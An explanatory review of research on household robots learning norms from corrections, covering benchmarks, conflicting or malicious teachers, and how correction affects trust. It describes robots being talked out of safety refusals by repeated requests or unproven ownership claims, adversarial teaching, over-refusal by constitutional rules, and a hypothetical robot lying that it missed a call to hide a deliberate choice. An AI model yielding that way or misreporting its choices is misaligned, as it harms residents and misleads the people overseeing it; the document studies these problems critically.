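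The drawback is that the robot learns to keep a kind of memory only after somebody has needed one and found it missing. Robots can avoid this loss for norms, because a spoken correction takes up almost no storage. The sightings in Wang and Srivastava's study took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, and a household's corrections would take up far less. A robot could delete most of its video and still keep every correction word for word.

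### LUDIUS: following rules that someone else wrote

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models follow household rules they already have. It is a simulated benchmark in which a language model controls a household robot that can talk, walk, fetch things and operate devices. Its 750 scored episodes span six simulated weeks. Three weeks follow ordinary households, and the others focus on requests involving several people, on safety and on one family's customs.

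To pass an episode about a rule, the robot has to follow the rule and still do what the person wants. For example, one household allows no speakers after 10 p.m., and a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. Refusing the request counts as a failure.

| Model | Ordinary households | Several people | Safety | One family's customs | All episodes |
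|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.8% | 77% | 78% | 85% | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.0% | 71% | 79% | 87% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.6% | 71% | 86% | 82% | 80.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78.0% | 63% | 77% | 87% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 71.1% | 56% | 72% | 72% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 13% | 22% | 37% | 24.3% |

The family in the customs week is celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. Its rules include serving elders before children and using both hands to give an elder something. A model could have learned these customs in training, so Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes. In those episodes, for instance, the robot had to serve children first and give things to elders with one hand.

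Seven models passed 57 of the 77 combinations of model and episode under the original rules, and passed 56 of those 57 again under the reversed rules. In the one failure, Gemini 4 Argon kept searching its memory until it ran out of allowed calls, so a preference for the usual custom wasn't clearly the cause. This is good evidence that the models were reading the rules, but it covers only one family's customs and excludes the 20 combinations that failed under the original rules.

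The week with several people was the hardest, and no model passed more than 77% of its episodes. It includes competing requests and situations where the robot must track who knows what. In the ordinary households, the best models from six developers passed 87.4% of episodes on average when they had to remember something about a person, but only 66.1% when they had to reason about what someone else knew or believed. A robot could therefore remember that Theo's wedding slideshow is a secret from Aria and still reveal it by misjudging what she already knows.

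In the ordinary households, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.0% of episodes when it had the full text of every earlier scene, and 77.4% when it could instead search a list of facts that another model call had extracted from those scenes. This seems to conflict with the finding that raw sightings beat notes, but Wang and Srivastava's robot saw only past sightings of the object it was looking for. The two results are consistent if a robot should store the original records but read only the relevant ones. That approach would also suit corrections, since the robot could use the short rule to find what Casey actually said.

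LUDIUS measures only whether a robot follows rules, not whether it can form them. The benchmark supplies the household rules, and the researchers' software keeps them in the model's instructions all week, so the robot never has to notice a correction, decide whether it should last, or recall the rule later. Before each episode, the model also receives a history in which the robot always behaved correctly, regardless of what the model actually did.

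Some episodes include corrections. In one, a resident sees the robot pick up a grapefruit drink and says, "I don't drink that anymore." The robot passes if it puts the drink back. Models scored about 88% on this skill, but the episode doesn't test whether the robot would bring the same drink again the next day.

TellOnce's experiments supply the missing step, because agents had to form rules from corrections and then apply them to new tasks without help. In a household version, Casey could object to the vacuuming on Monday, and researchers could check the robot's stored rule that night and its behaviour during a call on Thursday. They should report the two results separately, because a high score for following rules can hide poor learning. If a robot formed the right rule from 60% of corrections and followed 86% of those rules, it would act on only about 52% of the corrections.

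## Who may teach a robot a norm, and what if teachers disagree or mean harm?

A robot that can turn corrections into standing rules can also store bad rules. So far most corrections have come from Casey, who lives there, knows whose mug is whose and means well, but other teachers will be less reliable.

| Teacher | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without standing | A dinner guest says, "From now on, keep the dog out of the kitchen." | Keep the dog out tonight, and ask a resident before storing a rule |
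| Two residents who disagree | Casey wants the hall light off at night and Blake wants it on | Tell each what the other wants and suggest a compromise |
| Someone sincere but wrong | A porter tells a hospital robot that a trolley belongs on Ward 3, but its label says Ward 5 | Check the hospital's records |
| Someone who means harm | A visitor tells the robot to keep a patient's call button out of reach | Refuse, whoever asks and however often |

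Each of these responses works only for some problems. The robot can check records to settle where the trolley goes, but looking at the hall light won't show whether it should be on. A compromise suits Casey and Blake, but moving the call button half out of reach would make no sense. Checking the speaker's role would stop the guest from making rules, but it wouldn't stop a resident who means harm.

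The robot often won't know whether a teacher means harm. The visitor may be a relative who thinks the patient keeps pressing the button in his sleep. So the robot needs checks that don't depend on knowing a teacher's motives.

Who may teach a robot a norm also depends on what the norm covers. A child can't change the rule about biscuits, but she can reasonably tell the robot to stay out of her room, and anybody should be able to stop a robot that is hurting them. A robot can usually accept "don't" from more people than "go ahead", because holding back tends to do less harm. But holding back can also be harmful, as when a visitor tells the robot not to deliver a patient's medicine.

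### Five conditions for saying yes

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions a robot should check before it accepts a directive such as "Lock the front door at ten every night."

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to lock the door?
2. Capacity: can it turn the key, both normally and right now?
3. Goal priority and timing: is it free at ten, or is it helping Casey upstairs?
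4. Social role and obligation: does Blake's role oblige the robot to do this? A guest's would not.
5. Normative permissibility: would locking the door break another norm, for instance by shutting out Casey, who has gone to the bins without a key?

Briggs and Scheutz meant their five conditions for single commands. With a standing rule, the robot has to check the conditions at different times. Blake's authority matters mainly when Blake teaches the rule, while the other four conditions can change from night to night. If the robot checked those four only when it learned the rule, it would eventually lock Casey out. If it rejected the rule because its arm was broken at the time, it would lose a good rule over a temporary fault.

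In DIARC, the last two conditions come together in one formula:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to refuse. The obligation depends on the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue any goal except those reserved for an administrator. In this version, permission to refuse comes only from the principle that nobody has to do something unsafe. A household could use the same two levels by letting guests ask for a glass of water but allowing only Casey and Blake to set new standing rules.

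The demonstration shows a weakness. A small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface refused a command to walk forward because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception and walked at the next command.

That is reasonable if the person is trustworthy and standing close by, but the robot's reasoning, as described, includes no check for either condition. If a robot accepts every reassurance, anyone can talk it out of its safety rule. The Yale robot similarly refused a second user, then gave in when he claimed ownership without evidence.

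In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues give examples of robots that make mistakes by ignoring roles. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another leaves the common room of a care home, where it is supposed to be available, because a resident wants help in her room. The first is clearly a mistake, but the resident may have nobody else to ask. A robot that took requests only from supervisors would leave her waiting, so it should at least pass her request to the staff.

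### When two residents disagree

Casey and Blake both pass the test of social role, so it can't settle an argument between them. In LUDIUS, a robot facing conflicting requests from two residents has to name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. Kim and colleagues count simply carrying out one request as a failure. For example, if one resident has asked for the scissors and another picks up the only pair, the robot should mention that someone else is waiting for them.

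People can also settle some conflicts in advance. *COMMET* (2025) describes a robot that has to put an apple in the sink while somebody is washing their hands there. Users mark which solution they prefer in examples of such conflicts and how serious each conflict seems. The robot then compares new situations with these examples. This avoids a discussion each time, but the person at the sink may not be the one who marked the examples.

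If nobody is available to decide, the robot needs a way to choose between conflicting norms. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), the robot first compares the norms' priorities. If it can't keep both norms, it may break the lower-ranked one. If the norms rank equally or are unranked, each gets a weight for its importance, and the robot keeps the combination with the greatest total weight.

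Their planner uses these weights to compare whole courses of action. The robot may suspend a norm for a while, but pays its weight for every time step:

violation cost = Σₜ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

Here γ is 0.99, so each step of delay makes a violation count 1% less. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keeping the rooms clean (weight 1), not interrupting people who are talking (5), avoiding damage to itself (200) and not letting people get hurt (40,000).

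| Situation | Cost of each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum now: 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass would damage the robot and could injure a person | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum now: 200 | Vacuum |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warn, then leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum now: 200 | Interrupt the call |

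The 5,001 is the sum of 1 for one step with a dirty room and 5,000 for a 12.5% chance that the person walks in and gets hurt (0.125 × 40,000).

The last choice is odd because the robot gives the warning and then leaves broken glass on the floor forever. Later violations count for less, so a room that stays dirty forever carries a total penalty of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If each step of delay reduced a violation's penalty by 0.5% instead of 1%, the total would be 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

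Something similar could happen with rules from two teachers. Casey has banned vacuuming during calls, and Blake wants the hall clean whenever guests are there. Casey's call will last another 30 minutes, the guests arrive in 20, and vacuuming takes 10. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for each minute it vacuums during the call and 1 point for each minute guests are in a dirty hall, with no discounting.

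- If the robot vacuums now, Casey has 10 minutes of noise, which costs 50.
- If it waits for the call to end, the guests see a dirty hall for 20 minutes, which costs 20.
- If it sweeps with a broom, which takes 25 minutes, they see a dirty hall for 5 minutes, which costs 5.

The robot should sweep, and neither resident has much to complain about. If it has no broom, it should wait. But if Blake's rule had a weight of 3, the penalty for waiting would be 60, and the robot should vacuum during the call. The residents are therefore left to argue about the weights, and both have a reason to exaggerate the importance of their own rules. A strict ranking leaves less room for exaggeration, but if quiet outranked cleanliness, one second of noise would count for more than a month of dirt.

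Someone must also supply the planner with every norm and weight, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step the robot can keep or suspend each norm, so four norms give 16 combinations and thirty give over a billion. Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, a later method described by AIhub, treats each norm as a separate objective for a reinforcement learner. Its predecessor handled conflicts between norms awkwardly and needed retraining whenever a norm changed.

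In many disagreements, one person has the right to decide, so the robot doesn't need to weigh several people's norms against each other. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their system, SocialBot, can't do this, but it doesn't have to for Karli's private information. When someone asks what Karli likes, it checks Karli's permissions, whoever is asking. Likewise, Casey can decide about Casey's mug, and Blake about Blake's room. If they disagree about the hall, the television or other shared things, the robot should bring the disagreement to both of them.

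### Corrections that aren't true

People also misremember things. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, point out that most research on correcting robots studies whether the robot can use a correction, and rarely whether the robot should believe it. Their method, GAVA, treats a correction as a hypothesis until observation supports or contradicts it. The robot can accept the correction, reject it, inspect the world or ask the speaker.

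In one example, a robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so it gives the claim a probability of 0.5. The penalty for a wrong decision is 1 point, so accepting or rejecting the claim now would carry an average penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking a question and 0.10 for looking, so the robot goes to look. The cabinet is closed, so the robot still can't tell whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

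It can do this only because the simulator lists everything in the cabinet. If the robot had merely not seen a saltshaker, it could not determine whether the claim was true.

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each of 162 starting points, they wrote a true and a false claim about an object's location and phrased each claim in three ways, which gave 972 corrections. GAVA judged all of them correctly, as did a robot that always went to look. This mostly confirms that complete information is enough to judge a correction. A robot that always accepted the correction was right half the time, because half the corrections were true.

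The more informative experiment tested whether the robot could skip some checks. The researchers gave GAVA statistics from training games about where objects usually are. They raised the penalty for a wrong decision to 6, with penalties of 1 for each action and 1.75 for each question. A claim with a 0.5 probability of being true is then worth checking, because accepting it would carry an average penalty of 3. At a probability of 0.9, the average penalty is only 0.6, so the robot accepts the user's claim without checking.

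This version made four errors in 340 scenarios and four in a second set of 308. It saved the equivalent of a little over half an action per scenario compared with always looking. In the second set, a robot that used the same statistics but never looked or asked made 32 errors. However, GAVA had no clear advantage over a version that could ask questions but not inspect anything, so the study doesn't show that looking is generally better than asking.

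The statistics may help less with real people. The false claims in the study came from swapping one location for another, but a person who misremembers where the scissors are will often name the place where they usually are. The robot's statistics would then support the mistake. The study had no human participants, cameras or physical robots, and none of its simulated speakers meant to deceive. All the robots finished every task, so a wrong decision never did lasting damage.

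GAVA checks factual and procedural claims, such as where something is or whether a step will work, though the experiments tested only claims about locations. It can't check "shoes stay off the table" by looking at the table, because a norm depends on whether the teacher has the right to set it. But if Blake says, "Don't, that's Casey's," about a mug that the household shares, the robot can ask Casey whose mug it is while still accepting that it should leave Casey's things alone.

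### Rules that no user can teach away

A malicious teacher may be a resident who is entitled to teach the robot and who gets all the facts right. If the robot learns norms by adding up what people tell it, enough bad teaching will outweigh the good. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, addressed this by giving their norm-learning program five principles that teaching could not change. The program must not harm anyone, treat anyone unfairly, restrict anyone's freedom or keep anyone from resources, and it must help others.

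The program checks what people teach it against these principles. It classifies kicking a dog as a way of harming an agent, so it still treats this as wrong however many people say otherwise. If no principle applies, it learns whatever its teachers say.

To test this, Olson and Forbus took examples of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed all the judgements, so that both hitting people and eating with one's fingers became duties. The program got all 34 moral cases wrong without the principles, but with them it got 28 right and still learned 74 of the 75 harmless conventions. It rejected only talking back to a teacher, which it had linked to harm.

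The six failures all concerned duties to help. The program resisted all 27 attempts to make it approve of something forbidden, but only one of seven attempts to make it disapprove of helping. This is because a ban on harm covers every kind of harm, including kicking, but a duty to help doesn't require every kind of help. The program therefore can't deduce from a duty to help that it should share something or assist a particular injured person. In a hospital, a robot that had learned not to help could do as much damage as one that had learned to hurt people.

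A written constitution can set fixed limits for a language-model robot. One rule in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* puts human safety and well-being above all other goals, including efficiency. Sermanet and colleagues had a model judge whether an instruction violated the constitution in a given situation. They also told a model to behave badly but still obey its constitution, to test how much protection the written rules gave on their own. But even their amended rules sometimes disagreed with people's judgements, so a robot using them would still refuse some harmless requests and accept some harmful ones.

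The companies that make the underlying models also set limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the 2025 version ranked platform-wide rules first, then instructions from a product's developer, then those from the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the section "Stay in bounds" was meant to cover every reason for refusing a user or developer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but kept firm boundaries that users can't remove.

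If a manufacturer built a household robot on such a model, the manufacturer would be the developer, and Casey, Blake, the guest and the child would all be users. A ranking of platform, developer and user can stop any of them from teaching the robot something dangerous, but it puts all four at the same level, so the manufacturer would have to add rules for whose instructions take priority at home.

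When a robot reaches one of its limits, it should object even if it can't tell whether the person is malicious. Briggs and colleagues point out that an objection alerts someone who has made a mistake, and may protect other people from someone who means harm. The robot should also keep objecting if the person repeats a request that could cause harm. In one of the experiments they review, a robot protested when people told it to knock over a tower of cans it had just built, but gave in after three repeated requests. Giving in is harmless with cans, but a robot should refuse more firmly when the request involves a patient's call button.

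The wording of a refusal matters too. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, showed 200 people videos in which a worker made improper requests of a robot while a colleague was out of the room. The requests ranged from a prank to tampering with the colleague's pay. The results support direct, formal refusals that become sterner as the request gets worse. People found hints and chummy language uncanny or irritating. Nearly all participants were from North America, and politeness varies between cultures, so robots elsewhere may need a different manner.

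### Owners and everyone else

A household has good reasons to want its robot to defer to its members, who live with the consequences and know things the robot doesn't. For example, a family may say "Don't let Dad go out alone" because he has dementia and could get lost in the snow, but without that context the instruction sounds like false imprisonment. Briggs and colleagues also note that cultures differ in which norms they hold and how much weight they give them. If developers set fixed limits on things like table manners, they would spread one company's customs to millions of homes.

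Olson and Forbus would leave conventions to the community and fix only the moral principles. This division is sensible, but people disagree about which norms are moral and which are conventions. One of their examples is a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus reject this as a moral prohibition but accept that it could be a convention. A robot could therefore follow the rule in the home of a family that holds this belief, though the family might object to having it treated as a convention.

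The argument for limiting deference is that people often make rules that restrict others. Casey's father, a child, a lodger or a live-in carer may be absent when Casey teaches the robot, and may have no power to change what it learned. A robot could also enforce a cruel rule day and night, whereas a human carer might quietly make exceptions.

Current models may also be poor at protecting such people's privacy. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten vision-language models 8,707 generated household scenes in which different actions served different values. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against these preferences, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. Each scene had about seven possible actions, so if only one was right, random guessing would have been wrong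 about 85% of the time. A household therefore can't assume that its robot will put a lodger's privacy first when told to.

One way to balance these interests is to ask whom a rule restricts. If Casey says, "Don't let me order takeaway this month," the rule mainly affects Casey, and the robot can accept it immediately. A rule about the hall affects everyone who uses it, so the other residents should be able to object. A rule that has the robot watch or restrain another person, or withhold something from them, needs that person's agreement or a much stronger justification. The fixed limits should rule out the worst of these rules whatever the justification.

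Casey's father may be unable to agree to the rule about going out. The robot could accept the rule for now because the danger is serious, but it shouldn't keep the rule secret from him. If he asks why it is standing in front of the door, it should say Casey made the rule and offer to call Casey or go out with him. If there is a fire, it should get out of his way.

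## Does a robot that visibly takes correction earn trust?

After correcting a robot, people watch what it does next and decide how much to let it do. If the robot takes Casey's mug again after three corrections, Casey will probably stop explaining and start hiding the mug, and the robot will learn nothing more about mugs. People can also trust a robot too much. If it leaves the mug alone for a week, Casey might conclude that it can look after Casey's father for an afternoon.

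*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a willingness to depend on someone else's decisions when there is a risk of harm. It divides trustworthiness into ability (having the skills for the job), benevolence (having priorities that match yours) and integrity (keeping to principles you accept). A robot that drops the mug seems less able, while one that takes the mug knowing whose it is still seems able enough but may make Casey doubt its benevolence or integrity.

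### Trust while teaching

Chi and Malle have also measured how trust changes while people teach norms to a robot. In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023), 220 people taught a simulated healthcare robot over 15 trials. Their trust followed the robot's progress from trial to trial, but they became more willing to rely on the robot for new tasks only if it learned quickly.

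In a follow-up, Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested whether teaching a robot affects trust in it. They randomly assigned people either to teach the robot interactively or to supervise it. The robot made many mistakes at first and was nearly flawless by the end. Compared with the supervisors, the teachers:

- lost less trust when the robot made its early mistakes
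- trusted it more to do additional tasks
- took more of the credit for its improvement

These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly. This finding and the 2023 result seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the 2023 result concerns whether teachers became more willing to rely on the robot during training, while the 2024 result compares teachers with supervisors. People who taught a slow learner could think better of it than people who only supervised it, even if teaching it did not make them more willing to rely on it.

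The extra trust has at least two possible explanations, and only the first makes it reasonable. The first is that a teacher knows what the robot has and hasn't learned yet, so an early mistake looks like a gap in the lessons, while a supervisor may just see a robot that is bad at its job. The second is that people tend to think well of things they have worked on. Chi and Malle controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers were probably taking credit for progress that would have happened anyway.

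Tarakli (2026), in a thesis on teachable robots in education, also found that people who were more deeply involved in teaching a robot felt more invested in it. Whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on how it behaved and how transparent it was.

If this carries over to homes, people who live together will disagree about their robot. For example, Casey, who has taught it most of its rules, will forgive a lapse that convinces Blake, who has taught it nothing, that the robot is useless. Guests and patients may see the robot more as Blake does, because they also have to put up with it without having taught it anything.

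Chi and Malle found that people's trust in a robot also influences whether they instruct it or evaluate it. People who lose trust in a robot early may therefore teach it differently afterwards.

### Sorry, never again, and not doing it again

Suppose someone stops the robot with "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can then show three things:

- Acknowledgement: "Sorry, I didn't realise that was Casey's."
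- A promise: "I'll leave Casey's things alone from now on."
- Changed behaviour: on Thursday, it clears the table and leaves Casey's plate where it is.

The acknowledgement shows that the robot heard the correction and roughly understood it. The promise also states a rule, so Casey can correct its scope by saying, "You can take them once I've finished eating." But a language model can produce both sentences without saving anything for the next session, so neither shows that the robot has stored a rule.

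A small calculation shows how differently Casey should treat words and behaviour. Suppose Casey thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot stored the rule, and knows that it apologises and promises after every correction. A robot with the rule leaves the mug alone 90% of the time, while one without it still does so 50% of the time because it is often busy with something else.

| What Casey has seen | Chance that the robot stored the rule |
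|---|---|
| An apology and a promise | 50% |
| The same, then the robot leaves the mug alone once | 64% |
| The same, then it leaves the mug alone three times | 85% |
| The same, then it takes the mug on the fourth day | 54% |

Casey learns nothing from the apology and promise, since a robot that had stored no rule would have said the same. One lapse also cancels most of the evidence from three good days. People who quickly lose trust in a robot that repeats a mistake may be reasoning sensibly.

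### What words can repair

Most experiments on repairing trust test what a robot says after a mistake. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), put 100 people in a virtual warehouse, where a robot brought them boxes and they checked the serial numbers. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten deliveries. Depending on the group, it then stayed silent or gave one of four replies:

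- an apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- a denial, in which it insisted that it had picked the correct box
- an explanation: "I see, that was the wrong serial number."
- a promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

How well these replies worked depended on how people already felt about working with robots, especially after the second mistake. This was most true of promises, so a promise may work better for a robot whose owner already likes it than for one whose owner never wanted it.

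The same paper reviews earlier experiments, whose results conflict. Of seven studies of apologies, three found that they repaired trust, three found no effect and one found that they made things worse. Only two studies had tested the direct effect of promises. In one, a promise worked only when the robot also gave an explanation. In the other, a promise improved people's view of the robot's benevolence but not of its ability or integrity.

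Esterwood and Robert's *Three strikes and you are out!* tested the same four strategies with 240 people. None of the strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. In a 2023 World Economic Forum article, Esterwood advises making sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust, because otherwise the loss may be permanent. He also says, in the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, that a robot may improve after a mistake but never get the chance to show it.

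We can learn little from these results about a robot that keeps its promises. In the 2022 experiment, the robot promised to get the right box next time, and the fourth and fifth boxes were correct, but then it brought another wrong one. Its error rate was the same whatever it said, so the experiment compares ways of talking about a problem that the robot never fixed. A household robot that apologised once and then left Casey's things alone might earn much more trust.

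A wrong serial number is also an error, whereas a robot can break a norm on purpose. Kox and colleagues compared errors with deliberate choices in a simulated military mission. Participants followed a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, who was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

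The explanation repaired all three parts of perceived trustworthiness (ability, benevolence and integrity) when the partner had made an error, but only ability when the partner had made a choice. People reacted the same way to human and robot partners.

By this logic, "I didn't recognise Casey's mug" should repair more trust than "I took Casey's mug because clearing the table seemed more important." This is a problem for a robot that has to weigh conflicting norms, because it will sometimes break one deliberately for a good reason. When there is time, it would do better to ask Casey before taking the mug than to explain itself later.

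It also gives manufacturers an incentive to make their robots describe choices as errors. A robot that vacuumed during Casey's call so the hall would be ready for guests could say it hadn't noticed the call. That lie would probably repair more trust than the truth, but Casey would then try to fix the robot's hearing instead of its priorities.

Trust may still be repairable after a deliberate violation. A 2025 paper by Phillips and Malle is titled *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement*. Kox and colleagues also left out the excuse that a robot learning norms will need most often, that nobody had told it the rule. This excuse involves neither a failure to detect something nor a decision to accept a risk. People may accept it readily when a robot breaks a rule about one mug, but not at all when it reads someone's letters, because they will expect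 any robot to know better.

After a robot lets someone down, offering compensation seems to work better than apologising, denying responsibility, explaining itself or staying silent. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared these responses in an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly failed its human partner, through either poor performance or a moral violation. Moral violations did more damage than poor performance did to people's moral trust in the robot and their willingness to work with it again. Compensation increased trust and willingness to collaborate, and made people less uncomfortable.

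For Casey's mug, compensation might mean washing it and putting it back on the desk. Unlike an apology, this takes the robot some work, but it makes up for the last mistake without preventing the next one. A robot could take the mug every morning and return it every afternoon, fully compensating Casey each time without learning the norm.

### Watching a machine get better

Some of the best evidence on visible improvement comes from studies of software that makes predictions. Researchers have found that people often stop trusting an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a person. This is one form of algorithm aversion. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would be more forgiving if they could see the algorithm learning.

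Their 452 participants had to forecast the number of calls to a call centre, with a bonus for accuracy. They first practised for eight rounds. Some practised alone, while others also saw forecasts from an adviser, described as either an industry expert or prediction software, and found out how accurate these were. In the final round, everyone made a forecast, saw the adviser's, and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated the weight people gave to the advice:

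weight = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

If someone first guesses 5,000 calls, sees a forecast of 6,000 and moves to 5,400, they have given the advice a weight of 40%. The table shows the averages.

| Adviser | Record not seen | Seen to err without improving | Seen to err and improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

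When people saw the software err without improving, the weight they gave its advice fell by almost half. Seeing it improve made up most of that loss. Yet the improving software had a higher average error, 6.3% compared with 5.5% for the software that didn't improve, having started at 12.0%.

The participants' judgment was still defensible. From the fifth round on, the improving software's error was 5.1% or less, which was lower than the other software's average. Recent rounds are also a better guide to round nine than the first round is. Similarly, Casey should care more about whether the robot left the mug alone this week than about how often it took the mug in January.

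Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, got a similar result without having anyone watch the algorithm learn. They told people either that an algorithm for judging personality was right 80% of the time, or that it had improved from 60% to 70% to 80% over its first year. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.48 with the single figure and 5.00 with the improving record. Trust in a human psychologist was about 4.97 with either record. Their explanation is that people already assume humans learn from their mistakes but need evidence that an algorithm does.

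The benefit appears across several kinds of task. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 905 people on tasks including tattoo design, law, logistics and sales. They found that people's preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time.

In the call centre study, people gave the most weight to software whose mistakes they had never seen. Improvement only partly makes up for visible mistakes, so its effect on trust is no reason to make a robot start badly and let people watch it improve.

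Two experiments with robots suggest the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compares three robots that worked with people on simulated missions. The first assumed that people shared its priorities, the second learned their priorities but kept following its own, and the third learned their priorities and adopted them.

In one experiment, the robot started without useful information about people's priorities. The 24 participants trusted the robot that adopted their priorities more than either of the others, agreed with it more often and were more willing to rely on it. The comparison with the second robot is the useful one for norms, because that robot had learned what people wanted but didn't act on it. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) presents the same statistics, so the two papers are not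 independent evidence.

In the other experiment, with 30 people, the robot started with an informed estimate of people's priorities. When the robot adopted their priorities, people no longer agreed with it significantly more often, and they were less willing to rely on it than on the robot that didn't learn, though it isn't clear why. The gain in agreement may have disappeared partly because a robot with a good first guess has little left to correct, so people hardly see it adapt.

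A robot built on a language model would be closer to this second case, since it already knows most ordinary manners. People will expect a new robot to knock before entering, so learning to do that might not impress anyone. They are more likely to see that it has listened if it learns that this household never knocks on the study door because knocking wakes the dog.

### When the robot forgets

If the robot leaves Casey's mug alone for a week and then takes it again, Casey sees it improve and then relapse. Ayub and colleagues studied what happens to trust when a robot actually forgets what people have taught it.

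In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, by Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 40 students each taught a physical robot over five sessions. They showed the robot household objects on a table and named them. Later they asked it to find an object, and it pointed to one. Half taught a robot that trained only on the latest session's objects, which tends to overwrite what it learned before. The other half taught a robot that kept a separate record of each kind of object.

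| | Robot that forgot | Robot that kept records |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found correctly, first session | about 50% | about 50% |
| Objects found correctly, later sessions | about 27% | about 50% |
| Trust, averaged over all sessions (1 to 5) | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Workload, averaged over all sessions (0 to 100) | 28 | 26 |

Trust in the forgetful robot fell after the first session and stayed lower. Trust in the other robot didn't change significantly and averaged below the middle of the scale. The second robot's memory kept people from losing trust, but the robot was still wrong half the time, which gave them no reason to trust it more.

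The students who taught the forgetful robot didn't report significantly more work, so they probably lost trust mainly because the robot got things wrong, not because they were tired of repeating themselves. Fatigue might matter more in a home, where people would have to repeat a correction for months.

*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the study, with 60 people and 300 sessions. People again lost trust in a robot that forgot, and found it less competent and harder to use. They didn't find any version of the robot very trustworthy.

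These results temper the more hopeful ones from Chi and Malle, who had arranged for their virtual robot always to end up nearly flawless. Ayub's robots had to learn from whatever the students showed them, and neither improved. Teaching a robot may help people tolerate its early mistakes, but it evidently doesn't preserve their trust if the robot keeps making them.

Forgetting a norm makes a different impression from forgetting an object, though. Casey will think the robot has a bad memory if it forgets what a stapler is, but may think it doesn't care if it forgets that Casey's letters are private. Kox and colleagues' results suggest that the second impression would be harder to correct, even if the same software fault caused both lapses.

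### Trust the robot hasn't earned

People sometimes trust a machine more because of what it is called. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people to estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or let software do it. 43.6% let the software decide when it was called an "algorithm", compared with 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". Participants had not seen either one improve or been shown any record of its performance. A manufacturer that says its robot "learns your house rules" may get the same benefit before the robot has learned any.

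A polite acknowledgement could mislead people in a similar way. When a robot answers a correction with "Thanks, I'll remember that," Casey will reasonably assume that it has saved something. If it hasn't, Casey will stop watching the robot while it still needs supervision. An expressive manner may also make later mistakes do more damage to trust. Robohub describes an experiment in which errors by an animated robot, but not by an expressionless one, produced a pattern of brain activity linked to falling trust.

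A warm manner and a good record may also produce different kinds of trust. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel distinguish cognitive trust, which is trust in a robot's competence, from affective trust, which is more emotional. They found that a robot's performance affected only cognitive trust. Someone who has grown fond of a robot may therefore stay fond of it after it has broken several rules. This is harmless if they still check its work, but fondness is a poor reason to leave the robot alone with a patient.

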